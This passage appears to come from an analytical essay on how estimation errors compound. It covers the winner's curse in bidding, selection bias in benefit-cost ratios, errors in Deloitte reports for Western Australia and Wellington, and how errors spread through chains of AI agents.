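| Bidders | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shortfall of the lowest estimate | 5.6% | 8.5% | 11.6% | 15.4% |
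| Chance that the lowest estimate is below the true cost | 75% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

If five bidders all add 8% for profit, the winning bid is on average about 4.5% below cost. Shared errors weaken this effect, because choosing among bids selects only for the part of the error that differs between bidders.

The effect is stronger when bidders use tools of different quality. Suppose one of the five uses a model that tends to omit items, so its estimates average 15% too low, while the other four are unbiased. All five have a random error of 10%. The bidder with the faulty tool would win about 65% of the jobs instead of 20%. A small share of contractors with a bad tool can therefore win a large share of the signed contracts. The merge effect in schedules is similar, since the latest of several parallel activities sets the date.

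Public bodies face the same problem when they choose the project with the highest benefit-cost ratio, the value of its benefits divided by its costs. Overstated benefits and understated costs both raise the ratio. Suppose three options each have a true ratio of 2, and the estimates of benefits and costs are each uncertain by 20%. The best-looking option will typically have an estimated ratio of about 2.5, although it is no better than the others. If all three options have the same percentage error in cost, their ranking doesn't change, but the comparison with doing nothing is distorted because doing nothing has no construction cost to misjudge.

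A client can correct for selection by moving the winning figure back towards the average of the candidates. If the true costs of the candidates vary with a standard deviation of τ, and the errors in the estimates are independent with a standard deviation of σ, the expected cost of a chosen option is:

average + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (estimate − average)

If the estimates average $10 million, the lowest is $8 million, and τ and σ are both $1 million, the option with the lowest estimate should cost about $9 million. The client needs data from past projects to estimate σ, as it does for the corrected ranges.

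Eliasson uses this kind of selection to explain Swedish overruns, but optimism produces a similar pattern. *What do we want?* (2026), an article from the British higher education think tank HEPI, notes that English hospital trusts that merged between 1997 and 2006 consistently overestimated how far they would reduce capacity and planned treatment. In mergers between 2012 and 2022, trusts overestimated the benefits and underestimated the drawbacks. The article attributes this to optimism in the appraisals and warns that university mergers may have the same problem.

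### Western Australia's university merger study

Wrong totals also appeared soon afterwards in a cost-benefit study that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the state government on merging three Perth universities, the University of Western Australia, Curtin University and Murdoch University. The first headline, Times Higher Education's *Western Australia merger ‘could pay for itself 16 times over’* (2026), was very favourable and appeared on 12 October. Four days later, Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as ‘nonsense’* (2026) reported critics' complaints about flawed assumptions, "nice round numbers" and reference errors that looked like AI's work. By 22 October the government had told Deloitte to make changes, according to Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026).

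Stanciuc (2026) reports in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* that Guardian Australia later found incorrect sums in the study's appendix. Two costs of a merger between Curtin and UWA added up to A$659 million, but the study gave their total as A$399 million, 39% too low. Stanciuc had not checked the appendix. A government spokesperson said the state had been told that the errors did not change the modelling or the findings. The state, which had paid A$166,000 for the study, wrote to Deloitte to speed up a refund. Deloitte was to correct and reissue the study.

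The findings could be right if someone typed the total into the appendix and the model used the two separate costs. If the model used the total, the costs of that option were A$260 million too low. Readers can't tell from the published document which happened, but the state could ask for the workbook, change one of the two costs and see whether the ratio changes.

If a benefit-cost ratio of 16 was based on total costs of A$399 million, raising the costs to A$659 million while keeping the benefits the same would lower the ratio to 9.7. The merger would still look worthwhile, but another option might now look better. This is only an illustration, since the headline ratio may belong to a different option with other costs.

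Deloitte stated in the study that it had used generative AI to help gather research, summarise information and proofread, but this does not show that AI produced the A$399 million total. The references to nonexistent sources are a typical language-model error, and Stanciuc describes them as AI-generated. The wrong total has no comparable sign of AI use. Models rarely fail to add two short numbers, so if a model was involved, a missing row or an outdated figure is a more likely cause than bad arithmetic, and people make both of those mistakes in spreadsheets too. For example, if one of the two costs was A$260 million, the stated total is just the other cost.

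The merger was still a proposal, so the state could correct the study before acting on it. But news coverage had reported a favourable ratio for days before it reported critics' objections, and a full refund of the fee would equal only 0.06% of the discrepancy. A refund therefore does little to protect a client who has already committed money because of a wrong figure. In late November, Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026) reported that the state had suspended Deloitte from government work. The report was a single sentence without details, so it is weaker evidence than the refund request.

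### Wellington's staffing report

In New Zealand, a wrong figure circulated for much longer. Deloitte's NZ$435,000 report on Wellington City Council, published in November 2025, concluded that the council had 330 more staff than it needed. IT Brief's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026), which republishes a story by the public broadcaster RNZ, sets out what the council and others later found wrong:

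- Deloitte had double-counted current employees and vacant roles.
- It had used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group.
- It had counted every employee at a full-time salary regardless of hours worked, which helped to overstate staffing costs by NZ$21.5 million.
- It had assumed that any role with "project" in its title duplicated another job.

A council paper from late August 2026 called the assumptions behind the 330 "inherently flawed" and gave 284 as a more accurate number, before correcting for other doubtful assumptions. The original figure was at least 16% too high by the council's estimate, though the council has an interest in appearing less overstaffed. The NZ$21.5 million is a separate problem from the vacant roles because it concerns the cost of staff, not their number.

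Several of these errors inflate the estimated saving. Counting empty posts overstates the headcount, and counting part-time staff at full salary overstates average pay. If the saving is calculated as posts times average pay, the two errors compound. In a hypothetical case, a headcount 16% too high and average pay 10% too high would give a saving about 28% too high.

The mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview that AI had written "large chunks" of the report, without saying which. Deloitte had defended the report the week before, saying that it uses AI-enabled tools where appropriate, that a person must sign off any analysis and that it was satisfied with the conclusions. That statement neither confirms nor rules out that AI was used in this report. Using old data and treating a vacancy as an employee are errors of judgement that a person or a model could make. The articles on the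 case do not trace either the 330 or the NZ$21.5 million to AI.

| | Western Australia | Wellington |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | A$399m for costs totalling A$659m | 330 surplus staff, against the council's 284 |
| Who exposed it | Guardian Australia | News reports and a council paper |
| What Deloitte has said about AI | Used it for research, summaries and proofreading | Uses AI tools where appropriate, with human sign-off |
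| What others allege about AI | It invented references | It wrote large parts of the text |

The Wellington figure had about nine months to spread before the council paper corrected it. News Wire's *Wellington mayor says large chunks of the $435,000 Deloitte staffing report* (2026) reports that people quoted the 330 freely in debates about the council's size, and that the council proposed in August 2026 to abolish 144 roles and create 80. The article is labelled as AI-written, so it needs confirmation, and it does not establish that the 330 caused those cuts. It also quotes a union official who said in November that the report's fine print warned against relying on its assumptions for decisions. If so, people repeated the number without the warning. Anyone who quotes an estimate in a meeting paper should include its class, range and main assumption in the same sentence.

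### Errors passed between models and documents

These two cases show that wrong figures reach people who make decisions, but not how often. Some experiments described earlier measure how an error starts to spread. When Aravindan and Kejriwal put a wrong sum into the first lines of a solution, the small Ministral 3B usually built on the mistake, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost little or no accuracy. A strong model can therefore detect an inherited error if it has the numbers that produced it, but it can't recalculate a total it receives without them.

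Lijo's experiment is closer to office work, because one model drafted a brief and another reviewed it. When Lijo told the reviewer that the error rate was far lower than it really was, three-quarters of the planted errors ended up in the finished briefs.

A simple formula shows what happens in a longer chain. Suppose each agent adds e errors per hundred documents and corrects a share c of those it inherits. After k agents, the number of errors per hundred documents is:

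e × (1 − (1 − c)^k) / c

The table uses five new errors per hundred documents at each step.

| Share of inherited errors corrected | 1 agent | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 25% | 5 | 8.8 | 13.7 | 18.9 |
| 90% | 5 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

If agents correct even a quarter of the errors they inherit, errors level off at e/c, or 20 per hundred documents, where e is the rate of new errors and c is the fraction corrected. The formula applies only if all errors are equally easy to find. In practice, agents catch the easy ones early, and later agents also tend to miss the errors that remain, such as a wrong scale that affects every quantity.

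A correction also has to reach every place the old value appears. The GPT-6 models in *CivilCADBench* removed about 81% of the outdated values after a design change but wrote only about 48% of the new ones correctly. If a slab's thickness appears in five places and a model handles each independently at those rates, it removes all five old values 35% of the time and writes all five new ones correctly only 3% of the time. A real model's successes would probably cluster, which would raise both figures, but it would still be likely to produce a set of documents in which some show 100 millimetres and others 150.

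None of these experiments tracks a wrong figure into a bid, a budget or an order. A firm could test this on an old project by planting one wrong dimension in the takeoff, having its usual agents and staff produce the later documents, and recording where anyone first notices the error. In live work, it can keep each dimension in one cell that feeds the estimate, the schedule and the order. The firm also needs a list of everyone who has already received the figure, because correcting the cell does not change a bid the client has already opened.
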